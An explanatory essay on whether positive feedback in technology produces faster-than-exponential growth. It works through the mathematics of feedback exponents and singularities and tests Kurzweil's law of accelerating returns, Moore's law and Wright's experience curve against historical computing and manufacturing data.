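# Positive feedback loops in technological change: how they could produce faster-than-exponential growth, and what could stop them

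## What positive feedback is and which growth curves it can produce

People use technology to make better technology. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous chips, and machine tools cut the parts for more precise machine tools. According to a common account of technological change, this positive feedback drives processes such as Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and produces exponential growth (at a constant percentage rate) or superexponential growth (at a percentage rate that keeps rising). The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a well-known version in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), in which each stage of a technology supplies the methods for creating the next, and Moore's law is one case among many.

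The account claims both that growth is faster than exponential and that positive feedback is the cause. Evidence for the first claim does not by itself support the second. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, fitted curves to six long series on data storage, transmission and calculation, and in all six they could reject exponential growth in favour of faster growth. They did not test what caused it. The one mechanism they propose, in an appendix, concerns the timing of record-breaking inventions and involves no feedback. Whether feedback could produce such curves is a separate, mathematical question, and a fairly tractable one.

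A positive feedback loop is a process whose output raises the rate at which it makes more of that output. Negative feedback works the other way, as when a thermostat cuts the heating while the room warms. Compound interest is a positive feedback loop. If a savings account pays 10% a year, the interest joins the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest the next year. If the bank lowers the percentage rate as the balance grows, but gently enough that a bigger balance still earns more money each year than a smaller one, the loop is still positive, but the percentage growth declines each year. If the bank instead raises the rate as the balance grows, the percentage growth increases. All three accounts contain the same kind of loop and differ only in its strength.

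### One equation and its three regimes

The usual way to write this down is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology, for instance computing speed per dollar, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. The constant k sets the pace of growth. The feedback exponent, p, determines how strongly the current level of A affects further gains. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this exponent r and describes the growth regimes that its different values produce.

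Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1). When p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. When p is 1, the growth rate stays at k, so A grows exponentially with a fixed doubling time. When p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. There is no feedback at p = 0, where A rises in a straight line, and below 0 each advance slows the next in absolute terms. Feedback is therefore positive whenever p is above 0, but the growth rate rises only when p is above 1.

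If A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 a year, every version begins with growth of 10% a year. When p is not 1, the solution is A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p)), which gives (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5 and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for p = 1.5. When p = 1, the solution is the exponential e^(0.1t).

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| A after 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
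| A after 20 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| Growth rate at year 19 | 5% a year | 10% a year | 200% a year |
| Time for the first doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Time for the second doubling | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |

A curve can reach infinity at a finite date if its doubling times shrink fast enough. With p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the first takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1, the third 2.9, and so on. The endless series of doubling times adds up to only 20 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 20.

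The p = 0.5 column matters most for the argument about technology. A higher A makes further gains larger there, so the yearly gain nearly doubles over the 19 years, but the growth rate still halves. Evidence that better tools help to make better tools therefore shows that p is above 0. It does not show that the growth rate rises, or even that it stays constant, as it does in exponential growth.

An exponential record also does not show that p equals 1, because k may be changing. Outside inputs such as the number of researchers enter the equation through k. If p is 0.5 and k grows by 5% a year, the solution is exactly the p = 1 column, with growth of 10% a year forever. A weak loop with a growing workforce can therefore produce the same curve as a stronger loop with a constant workforce, and the curves diverge only when the growing workforce stops growing.

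### Elasticity, and why the exponent is hard to pin down

Economists treat p as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in one input causes while the other inputs stay the same. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the elasticity of a power function is its exponent. So p = 0.5 means a 1% higher technology level makes the yearly gain 0.5% larger.

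In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, the elasticities of the steps in a loop multiply, and the totals for separate loops add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% increase in computer speed makes chip designers 0.5% more productive, and that a 1% increase in designers' productivity raises the pace of improvement by 0.8%. That loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the existing stock of knowledge also helps directly, with an elasticity of 0.7, the total is 1.1. The two loops together sustain acceleration, though neither would alone. Because elasticities within a loop multiply, one weak step lowers the whole loop's total, however strong the other steps are.

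Cunningham and colleagues allow elasticities to change over time. A process can have a total elasticity above 1 for some years and then drop below 1 as some input runs short, so growth accelerates and then slows. Ord adds that whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how dA/dt behaves at every future level of A, so an elasticity measured over a limited range is evidence about the curve's future course but cannot settle it.

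Even a constant exponent is hard to measure when it is near the threshold. In the same example with p = 0.9, 1 and 1.1, A reaches 5.7, 6.7 and 8.2 after 19 years. With noisy data and an uncertain k, those three records would be hard to tell apart, even though the growth rate declines forever in the first case and A reaches infinity in year 100 in the third.

### What a singularity in a model means

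A model's finite-time singularity is the date at which its equation reaches infinity. When A starts at 1, that date is 1/((p − 1)k). With k = 0.1, it is year 10 for p = 2 and year 20 for p = 1.5. In futurist writing, though, the "technological singularity" usually means a period of change too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil, who did much to spread the term, says that growth rates remain finite in his version.

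Modellers do not take the infinity literally. Nagy and colleagues call it "physically impossible" for performance to reach a singularity, and conclude that hyperbolic growth must break down before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity such as AI capability to become infinite. By the predicted date, some factor that the equation leaves out must have begun to limit growth. One such factor is the time each trip round the loop takes. Ord shows that this delay rules out a singularity unless it shrinks quickly towards zero.

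Some theorists have drawn the stronger conclusion that any model with a singularity is wrong. Anders Sandberg's 2010 survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a paper that set two conditions on any plausible history of knowledge. Knowledge must not become infinite at a finite future date, and it must not have been zero at a finite past date. An exponent above 1 violates the first condition, and an exponent below 1 violates the second (in the p = 0.5 example, A was zero 20 years before the start). Only p = 1 meets both, so exponential growth follows from the conditions alone, without any data.

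Sandberg objects that a simplified model of a complex process need not hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists treat as limits on where the theories apply. This seems the better view. Suppose the p = 1.5 process breaks down in year 15, five years before its singularity. By then A has reached 16, compared with 4.5 for the exponential, and is growing by 40% a year. A forecaster who rejected the model because of the singularity in year 20 would have missed this faster growth. However, defending the model this way requires an independent account of when it stops working, which the equation does not contain.

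Superexponential growth can also occur without a singularity. Every superexponential curve in the family dA/dt = kA^p has one, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the family. If dA/dt = kA log A, the growth rate rises without limit but A is finite at every date. With k = 0.1 and log A starting at 1, this process also begins at 10% a year. Its level multiplies by 5.6 in 10 years (compared with 4 for the hyperbola), by about 295 in 19 years and by about 595 in 20, and it stays finite after that. Growth rates that climb from 10% a month to 20%, then 30%, and so on in equal steps are also superexponential but never produce a singularity. The historical record has not distinguished between these possibilities. Nagy and colleagues could reject the plain exponential for their six series but could not choose between a hyperbola and faster-than-exponential curves that stay finite.

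### Braking and the logistic curve

The simplest way to stop a loop is to add a term that is negligible at first and grows faster than the feedback does:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

This is the logistic equation, and K is its ceiling. The growth rate is now k(1 − A/K). While A is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When A reaches half the ceiling, the growth rate has dropped to k/2 and the yearly gains, which had been rising, begin to shrink. As A approaches K, growth slows toward zero. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might follow such a curve if the universe holds a finite number of useful facts, because each discovery would leave fewer to find. Populations in a limited habitat follow it because of crowding.

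If k = 0.1 and A starts at 1 with a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve reaches 2.67 after 10 years, and the pure exponential reaches 2.72. After 19 years they are at 6.3 and 6.7, a gap of about 5%. By year 46 the logistic curve is at 50 and the exponential at 99. By year 100 the logistic curve is just under 100, while the exponential is above 22,000. Ord notes that the same kind of brake can slow superexponential growth, so a hyperbola may also turn out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve.

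Two processes with such different futures can therefore produce nearly the same early data, which makes them hard to tell apart in practice. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that this length had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) found that an S-curve also fitted METR's figures for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. They still consider continued exponential growth plausible, but argue that the data alone cannot rule out either curve, so choosing between them requires some account of what is driving the growth and what might slow it.

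### How the unit of measurement changes the curve

All of this assumes that A has a definite unit. That assumption is harmless for computing speed per dollar but not for skill or intelligence, and Ord uses chess to show why. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which are in effect the logarithm of the odds of winning, so a fixed difference in points always means the same odds. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 to odds of 100 to 1.

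A chess program might start level with a fixed opponent and gain 50 rating points a year. Its rating grows linearly, but its odds against the opponent rise by a third every year, which is exponential growth. If we ignore draws, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 91% in eight years and to 99% in sixteen, following the upper half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Since p describes how a measured quantity grows, it depends on the measure, even for the same program playing the same games, and is 0 for the rating and 1 for the odds.

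Switching between a measure and its logarithm can change the growth exponent, but Ord concludes that it doesn't change whether a singularity lies ahead, because if A reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of measure can make a difference if one of the measures has a ceiling. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures. Suppose a system gets 10% of its tasks wrong and the error rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine, and infinite after ten, when the system stops making mistakes on that kind of task. This growth is exactly hyperbolic, with p = 2, even though it involves no feedback.

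Ord thinks METR's task-length measure behaves somewhat like this one, so even an infinite value would show only perfect reliability on the kind of tasks in the test. An argument about feedback should use a unit that reflects how the technology affects its own improvement. If faster chips speed up chip design in proportion to calculations per second, the equation should use calculations per second. Researchers have no agreed unit of this kind for the intelligence of AI systems, and many of the models Ord describes use computational efficiency instead.

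## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the record of computing

Computing speed per dollar is a good test of whether feedback makes growth faster than exponential, because it has a definite unit and a record more than a century long. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, according to *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, they worked at computer workstations, where software settled many details of the next machine, and highly automated factories then built it. With a faster computer, engineers can check more designs in a week and finish a better chip sooner. They then use computers containing that chip to design its successor.

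Kurzweil describes another feedback loop, which works through spending. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, and part of that money pays for further improvement.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. A thousandfold gain had once taken 20 years but by then took 10, so the doubling time had fallen from two years to one. Kurzweil presented his law in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and gave a full derivation in the 2001 essay. In the essay, he plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

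### How the model produces a double exponential

The model starts with two quantities. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is computing speed per dollar. The clearest version is in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. It assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to speed:

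V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). In the terms used earlier, p is 1, because both steps of the loop have an elasticity of 1. The loop between computers and their designers therefore gives a constant doubling time, which Kurzweil calls a "regular Moore's Law".

His data had shrinking doubling times, so he added a third quantity, N, for the resources that people spend on computation. He assumed that N grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N times V:

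dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t). It is proportional to spending, so it rises exponentially too, and the solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

Suppose W starts at 1 and grows at first by 10% a year, while spending grows by 5% a year. After 20 years W is 31, compared with 7.4 if spending had stayed constant. After 40 years it is about 354,000, compared with 55, and its growth rate has reached 74% a year. But if spending levels off in year 20, the growth rate stays at 27% and W grows only exponentially from then on. All of the acceleration comes from spending, N, which the model assumes will rise at a fixed rate whatever happens to computers.

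(The 2001 essay has a slip at this point. Its final formula for V has the form a(b^(ct))^(dt), which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. The two exponents multiply to give b^(cdt²), so the growth rate climbs only in a straight line. The 2005 solution is correct.)

Kurzweil says that cheaper computing attracts more spending, but his equation leaves this out. If a 1% improvement in computing attracts 0.5% more spending, then dW/dt is proportional to W^1.5, and W follows the hyperbola that reached infinity in year 20 of the earlier example. Any positive response of this kind raises p above 1 and gives the model a finite-time singularity. If spending grows for outside reasons instead, the loop does not explain the acceleration. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil considers power laws with an exponent above 1 but rejects them, because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge with finite matter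 and energy and thinks the trends match a double exponential.

He also derives a loop that accelerates without outside help and without reaching a singularity. Its equation, dW/dt = W + W ln W, is close to the kA log A example from Ord and also gives a double exponential. Kurzweil justifies the extra term as a network effect. Each user of a network such as the internet gains in proportion to the logarithm of its size, so the total value to n users grows as n log n. This argument concerns a network's value to its users, and he gives no evidence that knowledge of computer design grows the same way. He seems to have chosen the term because it produces the curve he saw in the data. If so, the data cannot count as independent support for it.

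The spending version also works only if the loop between knowledge and speed has a strength of exactly 1. If the strength is 0.5 and spending grows by 5% a year, growth settles at a steady 10% a year instead of being double exponential, as in the earlier example of a weak loop with a growing workforce. Kurzweil calls his assumption about speed and knowledge conservative, because separate innovations in circuits and processor design multiply one another's effects. That argument concerns only how much speed a given amount of knowledge provides. He gives no argument for the other half of the loop, in which twice the computing power produces new knowledge twice as fast.

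### The measured record to the early 2000s

The fullest long series is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) by the economist William Nordhaus, who collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and compared them with arithmetic by hand. His unit is a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He rated the oldest machines by how fast they could add and recent ones by standard suites of test programs, then linked the ratings into one chain. To check whether errors had built up along the chain, a colleague timed a modern Dell computer on plain additions and multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this test and 410 billion times by the chained index, which is close agreement over such a wide range.

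Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, after inflation. Little of that fall came before the Second World War. The best pre-war machines worked 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk (Moravec's caption gives a thousandfold gain by 1940), and performance improved by around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was about the average for the whole economy. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five. The statistically most likely date for the break in this trend is 1944, though neighbouring years cannot be ruled out. From 1945 to 1980 computing per dollar doubled about every 1.9 years, and after 1980 about every 1.1 years.

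Growth was much faster in the middle of the record than at the start, and faster still at the end, but it did not accelerate smoothly as in Kurzweil's equation. Progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s before it sped up again, and Nordhaus could not find the cause. The early data are also sparse. For the years before 1940 he had 32 technologies, with reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12, and estimates for a single machine could differ by a factor of three. A curve based on the contrast between 1910 and 1990 therefore depends heavily on those few machines.

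Nagy and colleagues used a separate collection of data by Koh and Magee, who had fitted plain exponentials to it. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. Nagy's team kept only the record-setting devices, those that outperformed everything before them, because gaps in the data affect a series of records less. They also allowed for correlation between errors at nearby dates, which an ordinary regression ignores. Their main curve has a shape parameter, λ, that equals 1 − p in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. The best estimate of λ was below zero in all six series, so the estimate of p was above 1.

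They then compared this hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a pair of ordinary exponentials that meet at a break date. After a penalty for extra parameters, the pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, while the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The margins were too small for a firm ranking. Still, the success of the pair of exponentials matters because it involves no continuing acceleration, only growth at one constant rate and then at a higher one. A single step up in the growth rate, such as when electronics replaced gears and relays, would make the plain exponential fail just as a steadily rising rate would. Nagy and colleagues are wary of that reading as well, because anyone who allows one break has no good reason to exclude another, and a person choosing the segments by eye can make them support almost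 any conclusion.

### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi doubted that there was a regular exponential to explain. He argued that Moore's law "never was valid" and survived because people kept changing what it meant. Most data can be made to fit at least one of its versions. Gordon Moore's 1965 version concerned the chip with the lowest cost per component, and had the number of components doubling every year. By 1975 Moore was counting components on the most complex chips and expected a doubling every two years. In the 1980s the law became a doubling of transistors every 18 months, and in the 1990s a doubling of processor power, or of computing power at a fixed price, over the same interval.

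Tuomi's strongest example is Moore's own 1975 check of his forecast. Chips had grown about 20-fold in area since 1959, and components had shrunk enough to fit about 32 times as many into the same space. Together these explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Moore credited a further factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness" to get close to the 65,000 components he had predicted, although the newest chip he cited was a memory device of 16,384 bits.

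Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 by comparing two computers, in a passage quoted in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Rieber, 2014). He wrote that a machine he had used at MIT in 1967 cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, while one he had recently bought for $2,000 ran a billion. He added that if Tuomi was right, neither machine could have existed, and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear.

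If the MIT computer cost $3 million, speed per dollar rose about six-million-fold in 36 years, doubling every 1.6 years on average, ignoring inflation. But this comparison does not answer the objection. Rieber points out that Tuomi never called progress linear. Tuomi used "exponential" in its strict sense, while Kurzweil used it loosely for any very fast growth. Comparing two machines gives an average rate but does not show how speed per dollar changed in the years between them.

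Tuomi and Kurzweil hardly disagree about whether the growth rate was constant, since Kurzweil's law also says it was not. They disagree about whether the rate always changed in the same direction. In several parts of computing it did not. The capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years after 1998, and then only once between 2006 and 2010. Processor clock speeds stopped following their exponential trend in 2004, and a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book that projected the trend to 2016 proved far too high. However, Tuomi's criticism has more force against Moore's law as a rule about chips than against a claim about computing per dollar, which Rieber found still growing exponentially in 2014.

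### The record since 2005

Kurzweil also fitted a formula to his twentieth-century data, and it can now face data he did not have. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

which gives 0.00001 in 1900 and 2.5 billion in 2000. He extended it to predict that $1,000 would buy the processing power of a human brain around 2023. For the years from 2000 on he counted a simpler kind of operation, the kind that neural networks use, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. That change of unit brings the predicted dates forward by about six years, but it should not affect the growth rate afterwards.

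*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) is the newest update of the long series and extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For general-purpose processors (CPUs), it matches prices with scores on four standard benchmarks. For graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI systems run, it uses data from the research group Epoch AI that begin in 2006. The table compares these results and Nordhaus's with the formula, with all growth rates converted to doubling times for computing per dollar. The rows up to 2006 are from Nordhaus.

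| Period | Doubling time in the formula (years) | Measured doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 4.1 in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 | no clear trend |
| 1945–55 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1955–65 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2005–15 | 1.1 | 3.4 for CPUs, 2.1 for GPUs |
| 2015–22 | 1.0 | 21 for CPUs, 3.7 for GPUs |

The formula fits the late twentieth century tolerably well on average but fails after that, because doubling times grew when they should have kept shrinking. From 2006 to 2022, the formula predicts a 56,000-fold gain in computing per dollar, but GPUs, the faster-improving of the two kinds of chip, gained about 70-fold.

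The CPU figure for the last period probably exaggerates the slowdown. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them (the speed of a single task in decimal arithmetic) computing became more expensive. On the most favourable benchmark, the doubling time is about six years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users pushed prices up, and that the shortages after 2020 made the slowdown worse, though it began earlier. The GPU figures are for 32-bit arithmetic. AI developers have made further gains by calculating with fewer bits, but those gains would have to amount to a factor of about 800 to match the formula.

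Some of Kurzweil's admirers still see his curve in the data. *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a post by the investor Steve Jurvetson with a chart he later extended to 2016, describes a double exponential that has held for over 100 years. The scale of such a chart helps to explain the disagreement, because its vertical axis has to cover about 19 powers of ten. By 2016 the measured GPU trend had fallen some 30-fold behind the formula in ten years, but that gap is only about 8% of the chart's height, and a reader would take it for ordinary scatter.

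Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology, such as three-dimensional circuits, to take over. A late transition could in principle return growth to the curve he projected, but it had not done so by 2022.

### What a good fit can show about its cause

Even a perfect fit would not have established the cause, because growing budgets or one large jump between technologies can also produce such a curve. In their appendix, Nagy and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that involves no feedback. They suppose that an invention arrives when the last of many independent requirements is met, and that the costs of separate technologies add up. The statistics of latest arrivals then lead to performance curves that can be slower than exponential, exponential or hyperbolic, depending on how the waiting times are distributed.

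The timing of fast progress is a better guide to its cause than the shape of the growth curve. If better design tools were the main cause, progress should have been faster when engineers had better tools. In Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar doubled every 1.5 years between 1945 and 1955, when engineers still designed computers largely by hand. That is about twice as fast as between 1975 and 1985, when they had far better machines to work with. After 2005 their tools were better still, but the doubling time lengthened.

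Spending does not obviously explain the slowdown either. In Kurzweil's equation the growth rate is a constant multiplied by spending, so it can fall only if spending or the constant falls. Spending was probably rising. Nagy and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. If so, the "constant" fell, and each dollar and each unit of computing power produced less improvement than before.

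None of this disproves the loop. Faster computers surely help engineers design faster computers, and a loop with p between 0 and 1 could underlie all of these figures, hidden by changes in budgets and in the difficulty of the work. Because the long series record only the final results, researchers would have to measure each link separately to find the loop's strength, for instance by testing how much sooner a design team finishes when its computers run twice as fast.

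## How the chip industry kept Moore's law going

Since the 1960s, most of the fall in the cost of computing has come from packing smaller transistors more densely on a chip. Researchers can use the chip industry's records of prices, output and investment to examine some links in its feedback loops separately.

### What Moore observed

Moore (1965) was directing research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Putting twice as many components on the same piece of silicon, in the same package, roughly halved the cost of each one. Past some point, though, a crowded chip is so likely to contain a defect that the losses outweigh the saving. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a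 tenth of the cost per component. He based the trend on just five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He thought the obstacles were mainly financial. Manufacturers could raise the share of working chips "as high as is economically justified", he wrote, without any fundamental research.

Ten years later, Moore's *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) divided the growth so far among larger chips, finer lines and the "cleverness" that Tuomi later questioned. Much of the cleverness had been reclaiming wasted space. Connections and gaps between components took up a good part of the surface of early chips, but the densest memory design of 1975 had little space left to reclaim. Moore expected cleverness to increase the number of components by at most another factor of four. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking.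 Those two trends alone had doubled the number of components every 1.7 years, and he forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. Growth from cleverness was nearing the top of an S-curve while total growth still looked exponential.

### The market loop

In 1965, Moore predicted that cheaper components would spread electronics to new products, including home computers and automatic controls for cars. This is the first step of the spending loop Kurzweil described, in which buyers' money pays for further improvement.

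The loop is positive only if lower prices raise the industry's total revenue. Suppose the price of a transistor halves. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, meaning that people buy about 1.5% more for each 1% fall in price, they buy 2.8 times as many transistors and spend 41% more. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 41% more transistors but spend 29% less, and the industry has less money for its next improvement.

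Even when falling prices raise revenue, the loop may be weak. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in price raises revenue by about 0.5%. If firms spend a fixed share of revenue on research, their research spending also rises by about 0.5%. If 1% more research spending speeds up improvement by 0.6% (an invented figure), the loop adds only about 0.3 to the feedback exponent.

Some of the money came from outside the loop. Moore noted in 1965 that some military systems could hardly meet their size and weight limits without integrated circuits, and that the Apollo programme was using them too. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) reviews the industry's history country by country and concludes that government support was critical to its growth, especially in the early years.

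### Production and experience

Practice can also lower costs. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. This is Wright's law, or the experience curve:

y = Bx^(−w)

Here y is the cost of a unit, x is the number of units made so far, B is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how fast the cost falls. Each time x doubles, the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−w), called the learning rate. Engineers still use this formula in cost estimates such as *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026).

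Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%, which makes w about 0.32. The second unit costs $800, the fourth $640, the eighth $512 and the thousandth about $108. The next 20% saving takes another 1,000 units, and the one after that takes 2,000. The unit cost at a factory with constant yearly output therefore falls more and more slowly.

Experience can form a loop through sales, because it lowers costs, and lower prices raise sales, which add more experience. If prices follow costs and the elasticity of demand is ε, yearly sales are proportional to y^(−ε), where y is unit cost. Under Wright's law, y is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative output, so yearly sales are proportional to x^(wε). Yearly sales are also the rate at which x grows, so dx/dt = kx^(wε), and the feedback exponent for cumulative output is wε. With a 20% learning rate and a demand elasticity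 of 1.5, the exponent is 0.48, so the percentage growth rate of cumulative output falls over time. At the same learning rate, exponential growth would require a demand elasticity of 3.1.

At more typical elasticities of demand, the loop can't sustain exponential progress unless demand also grows for other reasons. In this example, if rising incomes and new uses increase demand by 10% a year at any given price, the loop nearly doubles that rate, so cumulative output eventually grows by about 19% a year and cost falls by about 6% a year.

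Applying Wright's law to chips also stretches its original meaning. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied better ways of making a fixed design. Chipmakers, however, replace their designs every few years.

### Why Wright's law can look like Moore's law

Wright's law relates cost to output, and Moore's law, in its general form, relates cost to the date. Sahal, a theorist of technological change, noticed that they become the same curve if output grows exponentially. Let cumulative output be x = Ce^(gt), where g is its growth rate. Putting this into Wright's law gives

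y = BC^(−w)e^(−wgt)

which is an exponential fall in cost at the rate m = wg. If cumulative output doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%, cost falls by 20% every two years and halves every 6.2 years. An analyst who plots this cost against the date finds Moore's law, and one who plots it against output finds Wright's. For cost to halve every two years at the same learning rate, cumulative output would have to grow 8.6-fold every two years. And for the percentage fall in cost to speed up, the growth of output would itself have to accelerate, or the learning rate would have to rise.

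Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors and memory chips to aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For each past year, they fitted every formula only to earlier data and compared its forecasts with what later happened.

| Formula | What unit cost depends on | Forecasting record |
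|---|---|---|
| Wright | All units made so far | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | All units made up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | The date | Close to Wright, slightly worse over long periods |
| Goddard | This year's output | Worst over short periods |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's output and all earlier output | Worst over long periods |
| Nordhaus | The date and all units made so far | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

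The formulas differed little in forecast error, except for Nordhaus's, which Nagy and colleagues dropped from the final comparison. Differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large. Nagy and colleagues' error model implies that a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Goddard's formula represents economies of scale, so its poor short-term forecasts suggest that past production matters as well as current scale.

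Sahal's result explains why Moore's and Wright's laws forecast almost equally well. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and the measured Wright exponent, w, was close to m/g, the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later found that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, with Wright's only slightly more accurate. Forecasting accuracy thus gives little reason to think that experience, rather than the passage of time, causes costs to fall.

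The same problem affects a model that explains Moore's law directly by positive feedback. *Exponential Self-Organization and Moore's Law* (Georgiev, Chatterjee and Iannacchione, 2016) fits data on Intel processors from 1971 to 2013 with equations in which transistor count, speed, power use and energy efficiency all raise one another. The equations predict that all four grow exponentially and that each is a power of the others, and the data match both predictions. In the fit, transistor count doubles about every 2.1 years and speed about every 1.8. But any two quantities that grow exponentially are powers of each other, whether or not either affects the other, so the fit is consistent with feedback but cannot test for it.

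### Does output lower cost, or does lower cost raise output?

An experience curve could appear even if nobody learned anything from experience. Suppose discoveries in another industry make a product cheaper every year. Customers buy more of it, so its cost falls as cumulative output rises, just as Wright's law predicts. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers need a case where output changed for reasons unrelated to cost.

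*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examines American arms production during the Second World War. Events at the front largely determined what the military ordered. Production also surged and then fell back, so experience did not rise in step with the date as it usually does. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943, four months after production began, and had dropped steeply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less continuously.

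Lafond and colleagues had monthly labour records for ships, aircraft and vehicles, costs for more than 500 military products, and indices of contract prices. A steady trend unrelated to experience with the product accounted for 33% of the fall in labour, 60% of the fall in product costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices. They conclude that experience and the trend mattered about equally. For product costs, allowing for the trend cut the estimated effect of experience, w, from 0.098 to 0.055, so a simple experience curve would have overstated the effect by almost 80%.

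The labour records are the strongest evidence that experience lowers costs. In the contract price data, the estimated effect of experience disappeared when the analysis allowed a separate trend for each branch of the military, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The measured effect of experience also includes the effect of anything else that grows with a product's output, including research on how to make it. If about half of a typical 20% learning rate is causal, w falls to roughly 0.16, and demand elasticity would have to be about 6 for the experience loop to sustain exponential growth by itself.

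Even in wartime, some plants gained experience because they were already improving. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) shows that procurement officers sent aircraft orders to the plants they expected to deliver fastest. To isolate the effect of demand on productivity, Ilzetzki looked at changes in a plant's orders that followed the military's demand for a whole class of aircraft, such as bombers, and had little to do with that plant. Each extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of 1%.

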